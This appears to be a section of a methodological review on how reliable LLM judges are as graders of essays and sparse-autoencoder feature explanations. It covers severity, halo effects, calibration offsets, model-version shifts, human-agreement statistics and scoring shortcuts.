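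Trained people differed much less on the English essays. The two human raters' average grades were only 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because 11 judges tend to span a wider range than two people. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which avoids this problem, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. However, human panels can do worse than the ASAP raters, as Wu's analysis of a university entrance examination shows.

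A judge's severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the ENEM essays, but on the English essays it graded below the human raters by 19 percent of the scale on average. Rewording the rubric hardly changed how the judges ranked by severity in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English. A severity correction estimated for one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

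As in Anand's experiment, adding judges helps more than collecting repeat grades from one judge. The published variance components imply that one ENEM grade from one judge has a dependability of 0.60, which would rise to 0.63 with three grades from the same judge and to 0.82 with one grade from each of three judges. All three figures describe agreement with the average of many similar judges, which may all grade more harshly than people do.

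### Which judge agrees best with people?

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes which judge seems to agree best with people. The ranking used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and, unlike a correlation, is partly sensitive to severity. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and corrected for it on the other half. The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029. Random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107, so the test found no clear effect.

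That null result is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge. The top five judges were within 0.031 of one another, so the test could not have confirmed a reversal among them. The test also ranked judges rather than essays or writers, so it can't show whether severity would change a comparison of two explanation methods.

### How the first halo result reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo by comparing every grade with the prediction of a many-facet Rasch model. The residual is the actual grade minus the predicted one, divided by the grade's expected spread. A judge's halo is the average correlation between its residuals on different competencies, taken over the ten possible pairs of the five competencies.

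When grading explanations, a judge would score high on this measure if it graded the tornado explanation better than predicted on both input fit and output effects, and the watermelon explanation worse than predicted on both. The measure can't show whether the judge's overall impression is wrong, because a judge that correctly rates an explanation higher than the rest of the panel does will also have positive residuals on every criterion.

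The preregistered test compared the judges' halo on the ENEM essays with that of the trained raters on two of the English sets. The judges' halo averaged 0.26. The human raters' halo ranged from 0 to 0.07 on one set and was 0.26 on the other, and the pooled figure was 0.15. The judges seemed to be at least as prone to halo as people, but their average exceeded the pooled human figure by only 0.016 more than the preregistered margin of 0.10.

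The LLM judges and the human raters had graded different essays with different rubrics, so Sunkavalli had 11 judges grade the same traits of the same English essays as the human raters. He then analyzed both groups together in one model.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

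No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. But the humans' halo figures had also risen sharply, even though their grades had not changed.

One likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores of everyone who graded it. With two human raters, each rater's overall impression strongly influences the estimate, so less of that impression remains in the residuals. With 11 judges added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who disagrees with them about an essay then has residuals in the same direction on every trait, even if the person is right. The ENEM analysis fits this explanation, since the human scores had a halo of 0.48 when analyzed alongside those of 12 judges.

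The second comparison is fairer because everyone graded the same essays, but it may be biased in the judges' favor. Sunkavalli ran it only after an independent reviewer had questioned the first, and considers the question unresolved. A better test would estimate each essay's quality from a separate group of graders, with equal numbers of people and models.

### Asking for one grade at a time

Halo in LLM judges is worth reducing even if people show more of it. Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges grade 125 ENEM essays using a separate call for each competency, instead of giving all five grades at once. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo decreased for five of the six judges. This analysis was exploratory, but the reduction is large enough to make separate calls worth trying.

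When a model gives all five grades in one answer, its earlier grades are in its context as it writes the later ones. Asking for each grade in a separate call prevents this but takes five times as many calls. The model can still form the same overall impression each time it reads the essay, which may be part of the remaining 0.16.

Grades with less halo are not necessarily more accurate, and the experiment with separate calls did not test accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch had language models grade one criterion at a time and also with the whole rubric at once, and reached the same main conclusions about accuracy either way.

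Agreement with human sub-scores is not a good test for halo either. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, had language models grade second-language learners' writing. An overall grade sometimes matched the human grades for one aspect better than a grade for that aspect did. A judge can therefore seem to grade organization well, for example, while only measuring the overall quality of the writing.

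The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* could be vulnerable to both halo and severity. In one call, a model grades the consistency of a feature's activating passages and the specificity of the feature's explanation, each from 1 to 5, and checks each passage against the explanation. The prompt includes instructions meant to keep these judgments separate, such as ignoring the explanation when grading consistency. An explanation enters the training data only if both grades are at least 4 and it matches at least 87.5 percent of the passages.

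Halo would make this double requirement less strict than it looks. If half of the explanations pass each cut-off, a quarter pass both when the two grades are unrelated, but half pass both when one overall impression determines both grades. Severity would have the opposite effect, because a judge one point harsher would reject every explanation that deserved a 4. The researchers inspected 50 of the accepted explanations and found them generally consistent with the passages, but this check can't reveal good explanations that the judge rejected.

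*fmxcoders* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which GPT-4o mini gives each feature two "independent" scores from 0 to 1 in the same answer, one for a shared high-level concept and one for surface patterns. A feature counts as semantic if the first score is above 0.7 and the second is below 0.3. Asking for the scores in separate calls would show whether giving a high score on one leads the judge to give a lower score on the other.

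### What a single offset can repair

The simplest correction for severity is to add a fixed offset to all of a judge's grades. The judge first grades some essays that people have already scored, called anchors, and the offset is the average difference between the human scores and the judge's. Sunkavalli tested this on other essays. With 100 anchors, the root-mean-square difference from the human score, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 to 160 points.

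The improvement is modest because severity is only one part of the error. The squares of the two parts add up:

error² = offset² + leftover².

Nova Lite's error was 216 points and its average offset was 148. Removing the offset would leave an error of √(216² − 148²) = 157 points. Nova 2 Lite's offset was only 23 points, so removing it would reduce the error only from 165 to 163.

More anchors would not help much. If the leftover error is 159 points, an offset from n anchors has a standard error of 159/√n, which makes the total error

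159 × √(1 + 1/n).

This gives 167 points for 10 anchors, 162 for 30 and 160 for 100, the same as the published results. Even an unlimited number of anchors would leave 159 points, which come from judges and people disagreeing about particular essays and from errors in the human scores. Those scores came from websites where students submit practice essays.

An offset matters more when a grade has to pass a cut-off. Sunkavalli compared Nova Lite's decisions at a pass mark of 600 with those based on the human scores.

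| Share of all essays | Before correction | After an offset from 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed | 56% | 10% |
| Wrongly passed | 1% | 16% |
| Total wrong | 57% | 26% |

Before the correction, the judge did worse than a rule that passes everyone. At least 56 percent of the essays deserved to pass, so that rule would be wrong about at most 44 percent. The correction added about 150 points to every grade, which fixed most of the wrongful fails but also lifted some weak essays over the pass mark. With explanations, a judge this severe would underestimate how many features are interpretable. The same correction would make that estimate more accurate, but the judge would still be wrong about many individual features.

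### When severity depends on quality

A single offset can't correct a judge that is harsher on good essays than on bad ones. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Across all the essays, the average judge was 88 points below the human score. Adding 88 points to every grade would leave the strongest essays 128 points too low and the weakest 150 points too high.

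Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Some essays are in the top fifth because the human grader was generous, so even a perfect judge would grade them lower on average. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by one human rater's grades and compared the judges with a second rater, whose errors should be unrelated to the grouping. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were still harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the judges tended to be harsher on weaker essays. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the problem exists, or in which direction, without checking the material being graded.

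An offset can also fail if a judge uses too little of the scale, a common problem in essay grading. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that the model's scores varied less than human scores on nearly every trait. In Lyu and Thompson's study, which used a nine-point scale, one GPT-OSS judge was only 0.12 points too lenient on average. But its grades clustered near the cut-off for an acceptable response, and its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than the workers'.

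A more flexible correction could stretch the scale or adjust different parts of it separately, but it needs more anchors. With 100 ENEM anchors, a linear correction lowered the error to 154 points, not clearly better than the offset's 160. Matching the whole distribution of human scores did worse, at 178. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a linear correction with a much more flexible one on chatbot answers. The linear correction was the better choice with 100 anchors, while the flexible one did better on every measure with 1,500.

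Even a linear correction may need more than a very small set of anchors. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the gain from rescaling was indistinguishable from zero with fewer than about 40 anchors. Putting the human-graded items in the judge's prompt as examples seemed to work better. A panel that has graded 40 explanations could try both and compare them on explanations it kept out of the prompt.

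### A new version is a new rater

Severity can change when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and all five differed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
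| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of change isn't predictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would appear 133 points worse even if their writing hadn't changed. A team comparing a new SAE with published grades from an older judge could likewise mistake a change of judge for a change in quality, unless it has the new judge regrade the old explanations.

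Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. Estimating a new offset for each version from 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, though any single attempt was typically off by about 7 points.

All 12 judges ran on Amazon's hosting service, so some of the changes could have come from the service rather than the models. Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having fixed copies of older and newer open models grade machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. On the main set of proposals, Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single offset could correct the difference.

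The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse. The newer version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same grade, and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of grade them, it found more in flawed proposals than in good ones. Rewording the grading prompt restored some of the spread in its grades. Adding an offset to the grades could have matched the old average, but it could not have separated proposals that had received the same grade.

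## When two annotators vouch for an LLM grader

Sunkavalli had a human score for every essay, so he could measure in detail how each judge's grades differed from the human scores. Papers on feature explanations rarely have so many human grades. More often, an LLM grades hundreds of explanations, two or three people regrade a few dozen, and the paper cites their agreement as a reason to trust the LLM.

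### Forty features and two researchers

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, it writes one explanation of the inputs, one of the outputs, and a third that links the two. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and, when amplified, promotes tokens such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". The linking explanation is that mentions of tourism make the model more likely to name particular destinations.

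The agent tests its input explanation by measuring the feature's activation on new sentences, and bases the output score on measured changes in the network's predictions. The grade for the linking explanation depends entirely on an LLM's judgment of the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the explanation, grades it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 passes.

To check these grades, two researchers separately rated the plausibility of the linking explanations for 40 features, without seeing the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues chose the features to cover several layers and low, middle and high scores. With a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, one researcher agreed with the judge on 38 features and the other on 37. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78.

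The 95 percent interval runs from about 84 to 99 percent for 38 matches out of 40, and from 80 to 97 percent for 37 matches. These intervals treat the 40 features as a random sample and the two researchers as fixed, so they don't account for the chance that other people would have judged differently.

### Agreement by chance

Two raters who pass nearly every explanation can agree often without reading any of them. If each passes 90 percent at random, both will pass a given explanation 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both will fail it 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82 percent of the time.

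Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed this chance level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 95 percent of explanations, kappa is 0.90 when each passes half of them, but only 0.72 when each passes 90 percent.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 features passed, but their other figures leave only two possibilities. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37 features, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies a chance agreement of 0.57. The researchers must therefore have passed either 28 and 27 features or 12 and 13. In both cases, the judge's kappa is about 0.88 with one researcher and 0.83 with the other, so the high match rate does not come from nearly every explanation passing.

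One weakness of kappa, which it shares with the intraclass correlation, is that it falls when the items are too alike. The next table assumes two raters who each judge 95 percent of explanations correctly and make independent mistakes.

| Share of explanations that are good | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 75.9% | 0.61 |
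| 97% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 0.33 |

The raters are equally accurate in all three rows, so a low kappa does not prove that they are careless. Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing four counts: how many explanations both raters passed, how many both failed, how many only the first passed, and how many only the second passed. Readers could then calculate agreement and kappa and see whether one rater is stricter.

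### A second judge agreed less often

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade the final explanations for all 250 features in the main experiment. Its pass decisions matched DeepSeek's for 80.4 percent of the linking explanations, a lower rate than either researcher's. DeepSeek must have passed at least 80 percent of these explanations, because 80 percent of the features passed all three tests. If GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 80 percent, chance agreement would be 68 percent and kappa only 0.39.

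The choice of features may explain part of the gap. About 64 percent of the 250 features passed all three tests with a linking grade of exactly 4, the lowest passing grade. Judges can easily disagree about such cases. The researchers rated 40 features with a deliberate spread of scores, which probably made agreement easier. The match rates of 95 and 92.5 percent may therefore overstate agreement on the full set.

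The same cluster of 4s makes the pass rate very sensitive to how strictly the judge grades. If the judge had graded every linking explanation one point lower, the share of features passing all three tests would have fallen from 80 to 16.4 percent. The agent might have recovered some of that loss, since it keeps revising explanations that fail.

Both researchers co-wrote the paper. They may understand its rubric better than outsiders would, but they may also share assumptions that outsiders would question.

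The two researchers' ratings give less support to another of the paper's results. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7 percent of 215 features have different input and output concepts. An LLM helped sort the features into three groups: the same concept at both ends, different but connected concepts, and concepts with no clear connection. When the two researchers applied these labels to the 40 features, they agreed on only 28, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.29. It would be at least one third if both had used the three labels in the same proportions, so their proportions must have differed. The 70.7 percent could change noticeably if a different person reviewed the labels.

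### Four other checks

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports a lower match rate but also gives kappa and its uncertainty. Its explanations describe "experts", the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that the network chooses between for each token. An LLM scorer reads an explanation and decides whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Two people also judged each of 150 explanation-passage pairs in this way.

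The human annotators agreed with each other 80.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.49) and with the LLM 85.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.60). Lasy and colleagues conclude that the LLM is a reliable substitute for a human rater. The data suggest that the LLM agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a fairly low standard here. The kappa of 0.60 also has a standard deviation of 0.15, so values from 0.30 to 0.90 are plausible.

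The 150 pairs contain less information than 150 independent pairs would. They come from only 25 experts, with six passages for each explanation, and if an explanation is vague, raters may disagree about all six. The reported standard deviation for agreement between people is 7 percentage points, about what 32 independent pairs would give.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, had three people repeat the LLM's entire procedure on 30 features. For each feature, a person wrote an explanation from activating passages, then guessed which of 15 new passages would activate it. These guesses matched those of the LLM, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 percent of the time, but the correlation between the features' human and LLM scores averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three people.

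A mismatch rate of 2.7 percent is compatible with a correlation of 0.74. The mismatches amount to about 12 of the 450 guesses each person made. If most features score 14 or 15 out of 15, one different guess can move a feature from the top of the ranking to the middle. The match rate is good evidence that GPT-5-mini makes similar guesses to people, but the correlation is only moderate evidence that it ranks features as people would. With 30 features, the correlation's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

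The user study adds little to the paper's comparison of SAEs. Jin and colleagues claim that their new training method does not make features harder to interpret, and five training runs with different random seeds are better evidence for this. The new SAEs averaged 0.9309 and the standard ones 0.9311, a much smaller difference than the one between individual runs.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on small networks whose inner workings the researchers already knew. Two LLM judges graded each agent's description of a component against a reference description on a three-level scale, and the lower grade counted. Two graduate students graded 68 of the descriptions with the same rubric, without knowing which agent had written them. Weighted kappa, which treats a one-level disagreement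 as less serious than a two-level one, was 0.83 between the two students and 0.76 between the lower human grade and the lower LLM grade.

A reference description makes grading much easier. The students and judges also graded, without a model answer, whether each agent's planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis. Kappa fell to 0.37 between the students and 0.44 between the students and the judges. Khan and colleagues therefore left this grade out of their benchmark's official measures. People who grade explanations of SAE features usually have no reference either, so their agreement may be closer to these lower figures.

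*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features. Both sorted the features into low-level, high-level and undiscernible, and graded their interpretability from 1 to 5. The overall shares of the three categories were nearly identical, and most pairs of grades were less than two points apart. The paper calls this strong agreement.

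Neither comparison shows that people and GPT-4o agreed about individual features. If both had assigned the categories at random in proportions of 50, 40 and 10 percent, their shares would match, but they would give a feature the same label only 42 percent of the time. The grades have the same problem as those of Chouman and colleagues' nine raters, because grades that are mostly high will often be close by chance. GPT-4o gave this SAE's features an average above 4.4. Two raters drawing grades at random with an average of 4.4 (for example, 55 percent fives, 32 percent fours, 11 percent threes and 2 percent twos) would be within one point of each other 84 percent of the time.

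| Study | People | Items | Agreement with the LLM | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 authors | 40 linking explanations | 38 and 37 matches; rank correlations 0.81 and 0.78 | Scores agree with human judgment |
| Lasy and colleagues | 2 per pair | 150 pairs of explanation and passage | 85.7%; kappa 0.60 | Reliable substitute for human judgment |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | 30 features, 450 guesses per person | 97.3%; correlation 0.74 | Suitable substitute for people |
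| Khan and colleagues | 2 graduate students | 68 component descriptions | Weighted kappa 0.76 | LLM grades are valid |
| Shi and colleagues | Human annotators | 100 features | Similar category shares; most grades less than 2 points apart | High degree of alignment |

The percentages in the table are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how often raters would agree by chance.

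### Severity, other methods and shared errors

The match rate between the judge and a person limits how much the two can differ in severity. In Liu and colleagues' study, the judge and one researcher disagreed on two features, so the numbers of features they passed can differ by at most two. But two people provide almost no information about how much severity varies among researchers. Even if each person's severity were known exactly, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation across researchers would run from about 0.4 to 32 times the estimate, far wider than for five people.

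The two LLM judges in Khan and colleagues' study also differed in severity. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the component descriptions of three of the four agents 0.07 to 0.10 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published scores use the lower grade for each description, so they are lower than either judge's own average.

A check on one method's explanations also can't show whether the judge grades other methods by the same standard. All 100 features in Shi and colleagues' check came from their own SAE, which led the older TopK SAE by roughly half a point in GPT-4o's grades. If people graded features from the newer SAE half a point lower than GPT-4o did but agreed with it about TopK features, most of the lead would disappear, even though most human and GPT-4o grades would still be less than two points apart.

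Khan and colleagues' check is better in this respect because it covered all four agents. The two LLM judges ranked the agents in the same order on how well they described each network's overall task, but each judge scored the agent from its own model family 5 or 6 percentage points higher than the other judge did. A single kappa for all four agents would not show this preference.

Agreement can also overstate accuracy if people and LLMs make the same mistakes. Suppose each of Lasy and colleagues' 150 pairs has one correct answer, errors in both directions are equally likely, and all raters err independently. The published agreement rates would then imply that each person is right about 89 percent of the time and the LLM about 96 percent. But if people and the LLM tend to misread the same explanations, both could be much less accurate and still produce the same agreement rates.

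Khan and colleagues give an example of an error that raters could easily share. One component calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An agent described the calculation correctly but added that the component attends more to positions containing "x", when it actually attends equally to all earlier positions. The description gets partial credit under the rubric because the researchers know how the network works. Without that knowledge, a person and an LLM might both give it full marks, and their agreement would count as evidence that the LLM is a good judge.

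### The 2024 case against an LLM score

Before most of these checks, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter standard to automatic scores in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, using tests from measurement theory, the branch of statistics behind educational testing. They calculated each score twice for the same concepts, including SAE features, and took a correlation of 0.9 between the two sets of results as the usual minimum. They also measured whether scores were consistent across subsets of the data.

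Li and colleagues rejected four scores as unreliable. For one of them, as in the first automated test in Anthropic's 2023 study, an LLM used an explanation to predict how strongly a concept would activate. They objected that such scores use few passages, citing an earlier design in which the LLM saw only four when writing an explanation. They instead proposed measuring the similarity of the words that activate a concept, which let them use more than 2,000 samples per concept. That calculation gives the same result each time on the same data, but this alone doesn't show that the result is right.

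The verdict on that score is now out of date, because both the models and the procedures have changed. Jin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, now use an LLM score themselves. They show the explainer 15 passages and have the judge predict only whether a feature activates, not how strongly. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the features' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE, and the ranking of the five SAEs stayed the same. Changing the judge is a different test from repeating one judge's measurement, and both judges come from OpenAI, but the result suggests that the judging step is now fairly consistent.

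Using too few passages is still a concern. The feature scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied changed so much with each new draw of ten passages that they would also fall far short of 0.9.

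## Asking graders to predict a feature instead of rating its explanation

In a prediction task, the grader reads the explanation and predicts which new passages activate the feature, and the researcher checks the answers against the network. No such check can settle a disagreement between two graders about whether the explanation "mentions of tornadoes and related terms" deserves a 4 or a 5.

Differences in strictness can still affect the result. One grader might say "yes" only to passages that name a tornado, while another accepts any storm. Suppose activating passages seem to fit the explanation better than other passages by one standard deviation on average. A grader who sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages will classify about 69 percent of each kind correctly. A grader who sets it one standard deviation higher will accept only 31 percent of the activating passages and reject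 93 percent of the others. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 69 percent for the first grader and 62 percent for the second, although they understand the explanation equally well.

A forced choice removes this difference. If each grader sees one passage that activates the feature and one that doesn't, and must choose which one activates it, each will be right 76 percent of the time.

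### Choosing between two passages

He et al. used a forced choice to compare explanations from five sources. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two passages with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. They didn't know which source each explanation came from.

| Source of the explanation | Average correct out of 50 | Share known without guessing |
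|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' explainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default explanations | 31.00 | 24% |

Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The last column assumes that annotators either knew the answer or picked a passage at random.

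The new explainer leads Neuronpedia's default explanations by 25 percentage points, which is large enough to trust. It leads Claude by only 6 points, and the 95 percent margin of error for that lead would be about 8 points if the annotators' answers were all independent, and up to 14 if they tended to miss the same features.

### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose's test gives graders no explanation. They see five passages and pick the one that doesn't activate a given feature. The human graders were the researchers themselves, and they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. On the passages with the strongest activations, they were right 78 percent of the time.

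Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the 56 features in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but people usually scored higher. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87.

The score for a single feature is still imprecise, because a person typically saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. With ten sets, a score of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 30 points. The test doesn't use explanations, so it can't compare them, and it suits comparing two SAEs better than comparing two explainers.

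### Why one explanation can cost $600 to check

A grader who sees two or five passages learns little about how well an explanation fits all of a network's inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, tried to measure this for neurons in two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker sees an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 pictures, and selects the ones that show a lizard. The worker isn't asked to rate the explanation and never sees the neuron's activations.

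The researchers then calculate the correlation between the workers' labels and the neuron's activations:

correlation = average of (standardized activation × standardized label).

Standardizing turns each value into a z-score. The correlation is high when the neuron is active on pictures that fit the explanation and inactive on the rest. Many earlier crowd studies couldn't check whether the neuron was inactive on the rest, because they showed workers only the pictures that activated it most.

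A task with 15 pictures costs 6 cents, or 0.4 cents per picture. Having three workers label all 50,000 pictures in the dataset would cost $600 (50,000 × 3 × $0.004) for one explanation of one neuron.

A small random sample takes less work to grade but is often useless. If one picture in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 180 pictures will contain no lizards about 84 percent of the time, leaving nothing to correlate.

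### Choosing which pictures to show

Importance sampling solves this problem by showing workers the informative pictures more often and then giving each one less weight. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, first estimates which pictures contain the concept. The sampler then picks pictures more often when the product of the neuron's standardized activation and SigLIP's standardized estimate is large in absolute value, because these pictures contribute most to the correlation. It also picks a fifth of the pictures uniformly at random, so that pictures SigLIP scored wrongly can still appear.

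Suppose 50 of the 50,000 pictures show lizards, all 50 are in a group of 100 likely candidates, and the sampler takes half of its pictures from that group. A sample of 180 will then include about 90 candidates, of which 45 show lizards. Each candidate was 250 times as likely to appear as in a random sample, so it counts as only 1/250 of a picture. The estimated share of lizard pictures is

45 × (1/250) / 180 = 0.001,

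which is correct. The sample contains 45 lizards, where a random one would contain 0.18 on average.

This method reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13, but the reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. For concepts that SigLIP could hardly recognize, importance sampling was only slightly more accurate than random sampling.

### Pooling noisy answers

The workers labeled about 23 percent of the pictures incorrectly in a test with known answers. When a concept is rare, an error rate this high can produce far more wrong marks than correct ones. At that rate, one worker labeling all 50,000 pictures would correctly mark about 38 lizards and wrongly mark about 11,500 other pictures as lizards. Taking the majority label from three workers would still leave about 6,700 wrong marks.

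Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a picture shows the concept. They start with a prior probability, either 5 percent for every picture or SigLIP's estimate for that picture, and convert it to odds. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

| "Yes" answers out of three | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 90% prior |
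|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.1% | 19% |
| 1 | No | 2% | 73% |
| 2 | Yes | 15% | 97% |
| 3 | Yes | 66% | Over 99% |

The calculation uses these probabilities as labels, so a doubtful picture has less influence than a clear one. Pooling answers this way cut the number of workers needed per picture to about a third. The last column also shows how much SigLIP can influence the result. If SigLIP gives a 90 percent probability of a lizard, the picture still counts as a probable lizard even when two of three workers answer "no".

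The rule assumes that workers make independent mistakes at the same rate on every picture. Under that assumption, an error rate of 23 percent could produce a Fleiss' kappa of at most 0.29, but the workers in the test had a kappa of 0.395. They may have made the same mistakes on difficult pictures, in which case three answers contain less information than the rule assumes.

### What $2,160 bought

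The main study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each network, with 180 pictures per explanation and three workers per picture. It cost $2,160. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with randomly chosen pictures and majority votes would have cost about $90,000, roughly 40 times as much.

An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a saving of about 150-fold. Its workers had an error rate of 13 percent, but it tested only five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. The final version tested ten neurons. The error rate may be even higher for vaguer explanations.

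With this design, the researchers expected their correlation estimates to be off by about 20 percent on average. A true correlation of 0.20 might be estimated as 0.16 or 0.24, so the estimates are too rough to separate two similar explanations of one neuron. Much of this error should cancel in an average over 100 neurons. SigLIP's estimates without any workers had only about 15 percent more error than the human study.

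Linear Explanations, a method that fits an explanation to the whole range of a neuron's activations, scored highest. Two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, possibly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce overly specific explanations. The best average correlation was only about 0.2, partly because many of these neurons respond to several things, such as trains and invertebrates. If a neuron responded equally to two unrelated and equally rare concepts, a perfect description of one of them would correlate at only about 0.71.

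The ranking may partly reflect the use of SigLIP. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its explanations, and the study also used it to choose pictures and set the priors. With SigLIP's priors, Linear Explanations scored 0.245 on ViT-B-16, and CLIP-Dissect, an older method, scored 0.157. With the 5 percent prior, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the study's researchers had also developed both methods.

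### A rule that never reads the explanation

A test with correct answers is still a bad test if graders can find those answers without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this flaw in Neuronpedia's stored results for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. In the test behind those results, an LLM reads an explanation and a 17-token passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen wrote a rule by which the answer is "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the explanation or the text. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLMs.

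The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. It cuts each activating passage around the feature's strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token 91 percent of the time. It then marks every token with at least 30 percent of the peak activation, so it nearly always marks the middle one. In passages that don't activate the feature, the software marks random tokens, but it restarts its random-number generator for each passage, so the marks always land in the same places and almost never in the middle.

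The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. The non-activating passages had an average of 3.6 marks. If these had fallen in truly random places, the middle token would have been marked about 21 percent of the time, and the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the LLMs.

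Another of Chen's rules avoids this uncertainty by counting the marks. Activating passages had only 1.9 marks on average, and the count alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969. On a small set of newer results for the model Gemma-2-2B, where the peak could be anywhere in the passage, the rule scored 0.981 and the LLMs scored 0.794.

These results mean that a high score doesn't prove the grader used the explanation, but they don't show that the LLMs took the shortcut. In a subset of 50 features, Chen found 16 passages for each LLM in which the middle token pointed to the wrong answer. Each LLM answered at least 14 of its 16 correctly, but 16 passages are too few to rule out some use of the shortcut.

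Chen also tested whether a grader can do well without the position cue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, predicted the activation of each token in passages cut at random places. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average. With mismatched explanations, the correlation fell to 0.013, so Jev was using the explanations. Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's centered passages, at 0.478, but the order of the features by score was similar on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The cue may therefore inflate scores more than it changes rankings, although the two sets of passages also differed in length and composition.

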